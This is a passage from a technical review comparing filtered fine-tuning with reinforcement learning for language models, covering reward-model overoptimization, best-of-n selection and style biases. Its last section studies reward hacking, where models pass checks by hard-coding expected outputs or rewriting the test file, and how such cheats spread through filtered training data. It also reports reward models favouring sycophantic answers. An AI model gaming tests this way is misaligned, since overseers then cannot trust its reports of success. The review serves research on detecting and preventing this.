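| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes, from mixed groups only | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT nearly matched PPO on Qwen and beat iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on new pairs of answers. RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. This result depended on clipping, since using the importance ratio without clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

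All the trained models improved greatly over the untrained ones, but some of that gain may come from better formatting. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) later rewarded a model on a counting task for stating an explicit answer, right or wrong, and its sampled accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. Nearly any method could teach a model to state an answer, so the differences among the trained models are better evidence about the algorithms than the gain they share.

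### Entropy within a run

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed at around iteration 100, and finished slightly behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a drop in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ on both models, and progress slowed once entropy settled at a low level. A model with low entropy writes similar answers on every attempt, so it rarely finds new solutions. KL divergence from the starting model also grew faster early in the RAFT++ runs.

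A likely contributor is how the two methods treat prompts the model already solves. If all four answers are correct, GRPO skips the prompt, but RAFT++ trains on all four. The average gradient over such answers is zero, so the update only reinforces whichever solutions happened to come up. Over many updates, this can make other solutions less likely.

Raising the upper clipping limit can also help stabilize entropy, without training on rejected answers. Xiong and colleagues raised it from 1.2 to 1.28 in the Llama runs, which lets unlikely tokens in correct answers gain more probability. Entropy became more stable, and RAFT++ improved in the later part of training. Entropy can also fall across separate rounds of filtering, and these losses accumulate.

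### Is GRPO mainly a better filter?

Reinforce, the simplest algorithm in the comparison, gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, without a baseline. On Llama it did worse than plain RAFT, even though it also trained on the wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues added parts of GRPO to Reinforce one at a time to find out which mattered.

Dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong improved the training reward most. Dropping prompts whose four answers were all correct did little alone, but dropping both kinds made entropy more stable and raised the reward slightly further. Dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. The researchers conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes from ignoring prompts with no correct answer. Reinforce-Rej, which drops both kinds of prompt and omits GRPO's normalisation, matched GRPO's accuracy with less drift from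 the starting model.

This explanation is mathematically plausible. On a prompt the model never solves, the true gradient of the success rate is zero, so penalising the four wrong answers adds only noise. A filter that keeps only correct answers automatically excludes these prompts. But excluding them can't be the full explanation. In one ablation, subtracting the group's average reward also gave every answer in an all-wrong group a weight of zero, yet it increased KL divergence and did not improve the reward.

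Later tests are also mixed. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to its implicit focus on prompts of medium difficulty. But in *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026), RAFT scored below the full reinforcement learning baseline on every test, and Reinforce-Rej made training unstable. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, Reinforce-Rej averaged 42.5%, compared with 46.7% for uniform sampling of the training data.

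### Making rejected answers safe to reuse

Wrong answers are most dangerous to train on when the trainer reuses them. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. Fine-tuning on a correct answer can raise its log-probability only to zero, but penalising a wrong answer can lower its log-probability without limit. If the trainer draws fresh samples, an answer that has become very unlikely almost never appears again, so it is rarely penalised further. In a fixed dataset the answer remains, and training keeps lowering its probability until the model starts to produce nonsense.

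TOPR gives correct answers full weight, as in ordinary fine-tuning. It weights a wrong answer by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one, capped at 1. A wrong answer that has become a hundred times less likely therefore gets one hundredth of the weight, so training does less to reduce its probability further.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this with the Llama 3 8B model on GSM8K and MATH. They used 16 and 32 answers per problem and drew no new samples during a pass. On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. PPO soon stopped improving because most of the data fell outside its clipping range. DPO did better but finished well below TOPR. A known weakness of DPO is that its objective can improve while the correct answer becomes less likely, as long as the wrong answer's probability falls further.

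Training on correct answers alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. The rejected answers helped most on questions where the model had found few or no correct answers. Part of the benefit came from better formatting, since TOPR was the only one of the four methods that greatly reduced how often answers lacked a readable final result.

Accuracy peaked when correct answers made up about 10–20% of the training signal, and dropped markedly above 50%. A baseline equal to the average reward, as in GRPO, always splits the training signal equally between correct and wrong answers, so it may not be the best choice for reused data. In an experiment over several rounds, the researchers drew 64 answers per problem, kept only the first correct one, and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. This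 method helped less in early rounds on MATH, where correct answers were scarce and worth keeping.

Wrong answers also differ in value. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned one model on 19,000 solutions with correct results and another on 19,000 with wrong results. All the solutions came from a public collection of a different model's reasoning. Training on the wrong solutions still helped a great deal, and that model scored only 5–10% below the other. Much of a failed solution can be sound, as in the software attempts that Slinko and colleagues studied, so penalising all of it also discourages good reasoning. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, because these are more useful for training than random errors.

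### The 2026 disagreements

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) call negative feedback "indispensable". They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per problem. The smallest, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 19.8% on five English mathematics tests before training, 25.6% after GRPO and 8.7% after RAFT. Under RAFT, the length of its answers fell to almost zero within 20 steps. A version of GRPO without its negative weights also collapsed and scored 17.0%.

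On the larger models, RAFT trailed GRPO by only just over one point. At 1.5 billion parameters, RAFT scored 36.0% and GRPO 37.3%, both above the starting 32.8%. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, RAFT scored 19.0% and GRPO 20.1%. The reward may also have contributed to the collapse. It included 0.1 points for correct formatting, and this version of RAFT kept the highest-scoring answer to every prompt, even if all eight were wrong. The model could therefore train on wrong but well-formatted answers, which a correctness filter would have removed.

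Chaudhry tested whether reinforcement learning's advantage comes from its data. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 or fewer integer-counting problems, such as filtering a range of numbers and summing what remains. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used correct answers drawn once from the base model. Chaudhry searched for good settings for this method over 27 runs, but used one standard recipe for GRPO, the reinforcement learning method.

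| Training prompts and method | Accuracy on 300 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% |
| Mixed difficulty, rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 69.6% |
| Mixed difficulty, GRPO | 78.8% |
| Only prompts solved 1–7 times out of 8, rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 66.9% |
| Same selected prompts, three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 70.1% |
| Same selected prompts, GRPO | 77.8% |

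Restricting filtered fine-tuning to the prompts that GRPO can learn from did not improve its results, contrary to Chaudhry's prediction. Three rounds with new samples recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO, or about 30%. This gain is uncertain, because running the same model on a different machine changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The remaining gap cannot be attributed to rejected answers alone, because GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, had a higher learning rate and used more samples.

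Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, for which there was little filtered data. Only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers to the mixed prompts came from the hard group. A cap on answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry didn't test one. GRPO did not widen the set of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts. On a 100-problem sample, the base model solved 98% and the GRPO models about 96%.

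These results don't contradict those of Xiong and colleagues, who sampled new answers at every iteration and used hundreds of thousands of problems. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that repeated filtered fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO, but its version used both correct and incorrect answers. The evidence that fresh samples help is therefore stronger than the evidence that rejected answers are always necessary. No experiment here varies fresh sampling and the use of rejected answers independently over a long run.

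*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of rejected answers. Reinforcing only correct answers raised the chance of success on one attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts. Penalising only wrong answers often matched GRPO. This fits the entropy results, since reinforcing a correct answer takes probability from all the others, while penalising a wrong one leaves more probability for many alternatives.

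### Choosing a method

Filtered fine-tuning is simpler and safer than GRPO. Developers can generate answers in bulk, inspect them, and train with ordinary supervised software, and rejected answers can't destabilise the model. GRPO must keep generating new answers during training, but it doesn't necessarily need more of them. On Chaudhry's mixed prompts, both methods sampled 19,200 answers, though GRPO trained on 23.0 million tokens and filtered fine-tuning on 15.9 million.

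If developers can draw new samples often, a positive-only method with clipping loses little accuracy, at least on the models Xiong and colleagues tested. Rejected answers are more valuable when the same samples must be reused for many updates, when correct answers are rare but not absent, or when users will draw several answers and need them to differ. Rejected answers may also be labelled more reliably than accepted ones, because a failed software test proves that a program is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass a weak test. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore trains only on rejected answers in such cases, and penalises them more strongly when more answers in the same group pass.

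Developers can also use filtered fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model's answers must then remain varied enough for reinforcement learning to explore. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, added PPO-style clipping to supervised training on long mathematics solutions, which prevented the fall in entropy they saw with the ordinary loss. With Qwen2.5-7B, clipping gave a slightly lower mathematics score than the ordinary loss before reinforcement learning (47.0% against 48.0%) but a slightly higher one afterwards (53.3% against 52.4%).

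## When does stronger selection make the answers worse?

A reward model's score is only an estimate of quality, so the answer that wins in best-of-n tends to be one the model has overrated. Khalaf and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to overpay because they are likely to have overestimated the item's value. Drawing more candidates makes the overrating worse. True reward may then rise more slowly than the score, or fall, depending on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

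### Ordinary errors and rare large ones

Suppose the true rewards of the base model's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reward model A scores each answer with an independent error drawn from the same bell curve. Reward model B scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining one has an average true reward, but B scores it higher than any other answer. The table shows the average result of best-of-n with each reward model.

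| n | Score of the winner under A | True reward under A | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |

Under A, half of the winner's score is error, but true reward keeps rising. Under B, true reward peaks around n = 130 and then falls, because 1,000 draws have a 63% chance of including at least one overrated answer. Yet B ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly and A only 75%, about the rate at which the RAFT reward model agreed with people. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much selection a reward model allows before the answers get worse. A verifier can have the same kind of flaw as B if its tests occasionally pass a program that cheats.

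Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for errors like A's. If true reward and error are independent, both follow bell curves, and the error averages zero, then the expected true reward of an answer with score s is

average true reward + (s − average true reward) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true reward and E the variance of the error. This always increases with s, so selecting higher scores cannot lower true reward on average. Nearly the same formula holds for small bounded errors. A fall needs something else, such as errors that depend on the answer's quality, or errors with a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the errors have a heavy tail and true rewards do not, the winner at large n is mostly the answer with the largest error, and its true reward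 drifts back towards the average.

One remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Averaging five models with independent errors like A's would raise true reward at n = 64 from 1.66 to 2.14. For errors like B's, taking the lowest score works better, because a bad answer then scores high only if every model overrates it. But reward models trained on similar data tend to overrate the same answers, and combining their scores can't remove an error they all share. A 2023 study by Eisenstein and others concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

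### The gold and proxy experiment

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes with the strength of selection in real language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model. As selection got stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

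Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and R the gain in gold reward over the base model's average. The best-of-n results fit

R(d) = d × (α − βd)

where α is the gain per unit of d at the start and β sets how quickly overoptimization erodes it. The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), so the gain peaks there, at α²/(4β). It is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, at about 10 nats.

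The decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Suppose the peak is at 4 nats, which best-of-148 reaches. The formula then gives 80% of the peak gain for best-of-8, 95% for best-of-1,000, and 66% for best-of-60,000. Even with a small n, repeated rounds with the same reward model can pass the peak. If fine-tuning reproduces the distribution of selected answers exactly, three rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to best-of-512, which is already past this peak, and six rounds would retain only 52% of the peak gain. Real fine-tuning reproduces it imperfectly, so the decline could come sooner or later.

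Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with the proxy's size. More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. When the answers came from a 6-billion-parameter model instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, selection raised the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

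For reinforcement learning, the best fit was

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it, so a KL limit that suits one method can't be carried over to the other. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward available at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

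The gold model and the proxies all belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the gold model labelled pairs more consistently than human raters do. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the value of n at which a reward model trained on human judgements would start to fail.

### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues call the value of n at the peak the hacking threshold and propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding it. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at percentile u of the proxy score. Best-of-n gives percentile u the density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the average true reward stops rising when

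∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

with u running from 0 to 1. HedgeTune estimates r(u) from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores, and solves this equation for n. Suppose true reward equals the percentile, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The best n is then 4, with an average true reward of 0.62, compared with 0.50 for an ideal version of r(u) = u without selection and 0.39 for best-of-16 with the flaw.

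As n grows, the average true reward has at most one peak or trough if r(u) itself has at most one. Their theorem wrongly extends this to any bounded true reward. For example, if r(u) = u − 0.3u¹⁰ + 0.1u¹⁰⁰⁰, the average rises to 0.76 at n = 12, falls to 0.73 at n = 150 and climbs to 0.79 by n = 10,000. A trainer who can't be sure that r(u) has at most one peak or trough should test widely spaced values of n, since the first peak in the average may not be the highest.

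In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy and true rewards disagree only on the top 5% of 60,000 answers. Soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50, after they tuned how strongly it favours high scores. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and found thresholds for those that showed reward hacking. If the proxy disagrees with the true reward throughout, it is best not to select at all.

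HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs true scores. A developer can get them from human raters or from a judge too expensive to use on every answer. The resulting threshold is an average over prompts and may be lower for a given prompt. The threshold is also specific to the base model that wrote the calibration answers. After a round of fine-tuning, high scores are more common, so the old threshold may be too high.

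### How much selection the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K the KL divergence that selection may use. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain over the base model is at most

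σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K applies even to a perfect reward, because moving K nats can shift the average of a bell curve by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-8 uses 1.20 nats, so it could gain at most 1.55σ, and with a perfect reward it gains 1.42σ. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. In this simplified model, the data contain no information about any other answer, so the trainer can at best find the top one among roughly 2pM.

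Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes preference data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so this rule lets n grow as a power of M. The gain grows much more slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used it to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward across all n. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The pattern held when about a third of the labels were wrong, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the exponential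 tilt.

Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. So the evidence is strong that extra preference data brings rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker for the square root specifically. Because these fits concern the height of the peak, the rule for setting K depends more on the theory than on them. The theorem shows only that selection beyond the limit is useless. It assumes an ideal proxy, equal to the expected true reward given the data. With such a proxy, harder selection never lowers true reward, and the actual declines come from the errors of trained proxies. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and trained policies to future work.

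### Is best-of-n the best method?

Even with n at its peak, another selection rule might do better. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that one can. They judge a method by average true reward and assume that the reward model has a small mean squared error, ε², over the base model's answers. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error over the selected answers can reach nε², which corresponds to a typical error of √n × ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from a chosen target model is at most about

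C × log(1/ε) / n + √n × ε

where C is a coverage coefficient, which is larger when the base model rarely writes the answers that the target favours. More samples shrink the first term, because the batch is more likely to include an excellent answer, but enlarge the other, which reflects overoptimization. In the worst case, even the best n leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while an ideal method's is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, leaving out constants and logarithms.

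Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each answer the weight

max(0, (r − λ) / β)

where r is the score, β controls caution and λ makes the average weight 1. If scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and β is 0.125, then λ is 0.5. The method discards the lower half of the answers, and the weight rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 4 at a score of 1. Drawing more samples only makes the output follow these weights more closely, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. With the right β, the method's worst-case shortfall matches the ideal one, but the right β depends on ε and C, which the developer may not know.

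Huang and colleagues tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, a gain about the size of its margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favoured the pessimistic method because the researchers tuned β but not n. They suspect that the pessimistic method's advantage is harder to see on tasks where answers are either right or wrong, since their theory implies that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal on such tasks.

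*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reaches the opposite conclusion because it makes different assumptions. It measures success by win rate and the reward model's error by how often it misranks two random answers. The rationale is that developers usually train reward models on comparisons, so the scale of the scores has little meaning. Mean squared error depends on that scale, but best-of-n does not. If the misranking rate is e, overoptimization lowers the win rate by at most about n × e, up to a logarithmic factor. Under these assumptions, no method can guarantee a much better overall result than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

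The two results don't contradict each other, because the worst cases for average reward involve rare answers with very high true rewards, which hardly affect a win rate. The right measure depends on how much harm a bad answer can do. Under reward model B, best-of-1,000 picks an overrated answer 63% of the time. If those answers were disastrous instead of average, average reward could fall without limit, but the win rate would still be at least 37%. Both guarantees also understate how well selection works when the reward model makes ordinary errors. Reward model A misranks a quarter of pairs, which makes the win-rate guarantee worthless by n = 4, even though selection with A never does any harm.

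Best-of-n still overoptimizes at large n under the win-rate measure. The paper's remedy is to draw many answers and return a random one from the top 1/M by score, where M controls how cautious the selection is. This is a threshold filter with an acceptance rate of 1/M. Under reward model B, a random answer from the top tenth has an average true reward of about 1.74 however many answers the trainer draws, compared with 1.19 for best-of-1,000 and 2.20 for best-of-64. When generating training data, drawing more answers is therefore safe if the acceptance rate stays fixed, but lowering the rate increases the risk.

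### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A fixed limit on selection applies equally to all high-scoring answers, including those whose scores are accurate. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead subtract a penalty from the score of each answer that looks unfamiliar. They train a small network, without labelled answers, to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the base model. The penalty is a constant times the network's squared prediction error, which is larger on unusual answers.

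The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same small reward model that failed for Huang and colleagues. They had trained the prediction network only on GSM8K problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
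|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The penalty still helped there, but it could not make up for the reward model's misleading scores.

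Some of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer also lacked the required final line, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th place. Answers without that line are unusual for this model, so the penalty partly enforces the format. Larger prediction networks matched the activations more closely but selected worse answers, apparently because they also predicted the activations for unusual answers well.

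When the answers are used as training data, a strong penalty on unfamiliar ones could also discard the examples from which the model has most to learn, because the correct answer to a prompt the base model rarely solves may itself be unusual. These tests don't measure this drawback.

### Which features get selected

Reward hacking in written answers often involves a style that raises the score without improving the content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers containing a feature such as bold type or a list, removed the feature, and had reward models and other judges choose between the two versions. They made 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased judge would prefer each version half the time.

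| Judge | Prefers the version with bold type | Prefers the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias, retrained from FsfairX to reduce bias | 77.5% | 84.0% |

A small amount of biased data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons from which they had removed every answer with bold type or lists. It preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. These pairs equalled only 0.7% of the data, but they raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold type raised the preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%.

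Best-of-n exploits these preferences, since adding a list is easier than improving an answer. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers contain a list, scores follow a bell curve, and a list adds one standard deviation to the score without affecting quality. Among answers that score 0.5 standard deviations above the average for answers without lists, 20% contain one. At 2 standard deviations above that average, the share is 53%, and at 3 it is 75%. The winner's score rises with n, so the share of selected answers with lists does too.

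Training can then build the style into the model. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO made the model use more bold type and lists, even when the reward model's training data had none. Repeating DPO on fresh answers from the updated model increased their use much more than a single pass with the same total number of prompts. One iteration on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as the single pass on 60,000. These experiments used DPO, but in rejection-sampling fine-tuning over several rounds, the reward model also scores answers that already have the style it rewards.

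More recent reward models have kept some of these biases and reversed others. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models and an older one. On grade-school math, the older model favoured long answers. Several of the newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, penalised length so much that they were more likely to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

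All five reward models favoured confident wording. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer, the models ranked it above a confident wrong answer 22.6% less often on average. All five were also sycophantic, meaning they preferred answers that agreed with the user. On questions where a model had already picked the right answer, adding a user's wrong suggestion made it prefer the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. One of the newer models did so 58% of the time. Filtering with such a model would teach the answering model to sound certain and agree with the user. Reward models can also penalise dialects, which affects some groups more than others.

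### Correcting one bias at a time

The simplest correction is to remove biased examples from the reward model's training data. When Zhang and colleagues dropped every pair that contained bold type or a list, they lost 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points on each of four kinds of test question. They did better by training the model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for format, with a penalty if the quality score correlated with the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy.

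Fixing one bias can make another worse. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several known biases. Its preference for bold type was weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists had grown from 68.5% to 84%. The newer models' dislike of long answers is a similar case, in which the correction went too far. Fein and colleagues suggest this happens because the misleading features are correlated with each other and with real quality, so suppressing one can redirect the bias instead of removing it.

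Their own correction changes a finished reward model without retraining it. They average the model's internal activations over long correct answers and over short ones, and take the difference as the direction that represents length. If p is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the activation for a new answer, the corrected activation is

h − (p · h) p

which has no component along p. On average across the five models, this cut the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same GSM8K question from 0.076 to 0.007, ignoring signs. Accuracy with best-of-64 rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length accounted for little of the remaining error in selection. A general test of reward model accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

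The same technique reduced the bias against expressions of uncertainty but did not solve sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also losing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Agreeing with the user is sometimes correct, and the signals for agreement and correctness overlap within the reward models.

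## Can cheating answers pass the filter and be learned?

Selecting strongly for high reward-model scores favors answers that the reward model overrates. A model can also pass a verifier without doing the task. For example, it can write a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs or overwrites the test file so that every solution passes. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate the cheat.

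### How filtering concentrates cheats

Suppose that a share p of the model's samples on one prompt solves the task, a share h passes the verifier by cheating, and the rest fail. The share of cheats among the accepted answers is then

h / (p + h)

The table shows the result when h is 0.5%.

| Samples that solve the task | Cheats among accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 9.1% |
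| 2% | 20% |

The filter multiplies the probabilities of honest solutions and cheats by the same factor, 1/(p + h), where p is the honest success rate and h is the cheating rate. Both become more common because the filter removes the failures, which greatly outnumber them on a hard prompt. If 5% of attempts are honest solutions and 1 in 200 is a cheat, a model that copied the accepted answers perfectly would cheat once in 11 attempts.

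Including more hard prompts therefore brings in more cheats. In the earlier example of three equal groups of prompts with success rates of 90%, 20% and 2%, suppose another 0.5% of the answers in each group are cheats that pass the filter. If the trainer draws four samples per prompt and keeps every accepted answer, 1.3% of the training set is cheats. Keeping one accepted answer per prompt, chosen at random, raises this to 2.3%. Drawing 64 samples and keeping one raises it to 6.8%, because most of the hardest prompts now contribute an answer, and a fifth of those answers are cheats.

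Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove that picking whichever of several answers a reward model scores highest makes a misbehaviour more common if higher-scoring answers show it more often, and less common if they show it less often. They also tested seven ways of training a model to be consistent with itself, using models they had first taught to misbehave. One method, fine-tuning on the best of three answers as chosen by a ranking model, reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. Selection was probably not the main reason, since fine-tuning on the model's own unselected answers explained much of the drop. All seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it.

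### Countdown-Code

To trace how cheats spread, researchers need to know which accepted answers are cheats. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where a simple calculation shows this. The model must use basic arithmetic to reach a target from a list of numbers, using each exactly once. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and a second file with the test. It returns edited versions of both, so it can cheat by changing the target to a number it can reach or by rewriting the test to accept anything.

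The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A cheat is an answer with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

The teacher, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 traces, each with summarised reasoning and an answer. The researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the returned test, as a developer without access to the true reward would. About 1.2% of these, or nearly 190, were cheats. The teacher occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, so h was probably higher on the problems where p was low.

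The researchers first trained eight smaller models with GRPO on the proxy reward and a small formatting reward, and only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on o4-mini's filtered traces before applying the same reinforcement learning. Cheating was near zero after fine-tuning but rose quickly in some models during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated over 96% of the time in the final evaluation, and their true reward fell.

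Other models were more resistant. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they did not test it.

A control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows that cheating answers in the fine-tuning data caused the later cheating. When the researchers removed those answers before fine-tuning and ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero. The model also seems to have learned how to cheat from the contaminated data. After training on them, it cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, while a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone always changed the target.

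To measure the effect of contamination, the researchers built sets of 2,000 traces in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on them. In all three, cheating appeared latest with 5% contamination. The Llama model's cheating rate eventually reached about 80% at every contamination level. The two Qwen models' cheating rates levelled off at 19% and 40% with 5% contamination, and at 45–52% with 10% or 20%.

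The proportion of cheats may matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated far more after fine-tuning on 2,000 traces that included 100 cheats than on 15,599 that included nearly 190, although the larger set also gave it much more practice at solving the task honestly. Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% through reinforcement learning alone, and its rates were lower after fine-tuning. The experiment had no set of 2,000 traces without cheats for comparison, so this drop does not show that the cheats made the model worse.

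The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language-model judge marked 3% of the HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests as cheating before any training, and 38% afterward. On harder LeetCode problems, the share reached 14%. These cheats took a different form, usually hard-coding the expected outputs.

### What carries over to self-generated data

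Countdown-Code fine-tuned student models only on a teacher's traces, then trained them with reinforcement learning. On the Countdown task, the students hardly cheated until reinforcement learning began. This is therefore not direct evidence that repeatedly filtering a model's own answers leads to widespread cheating.

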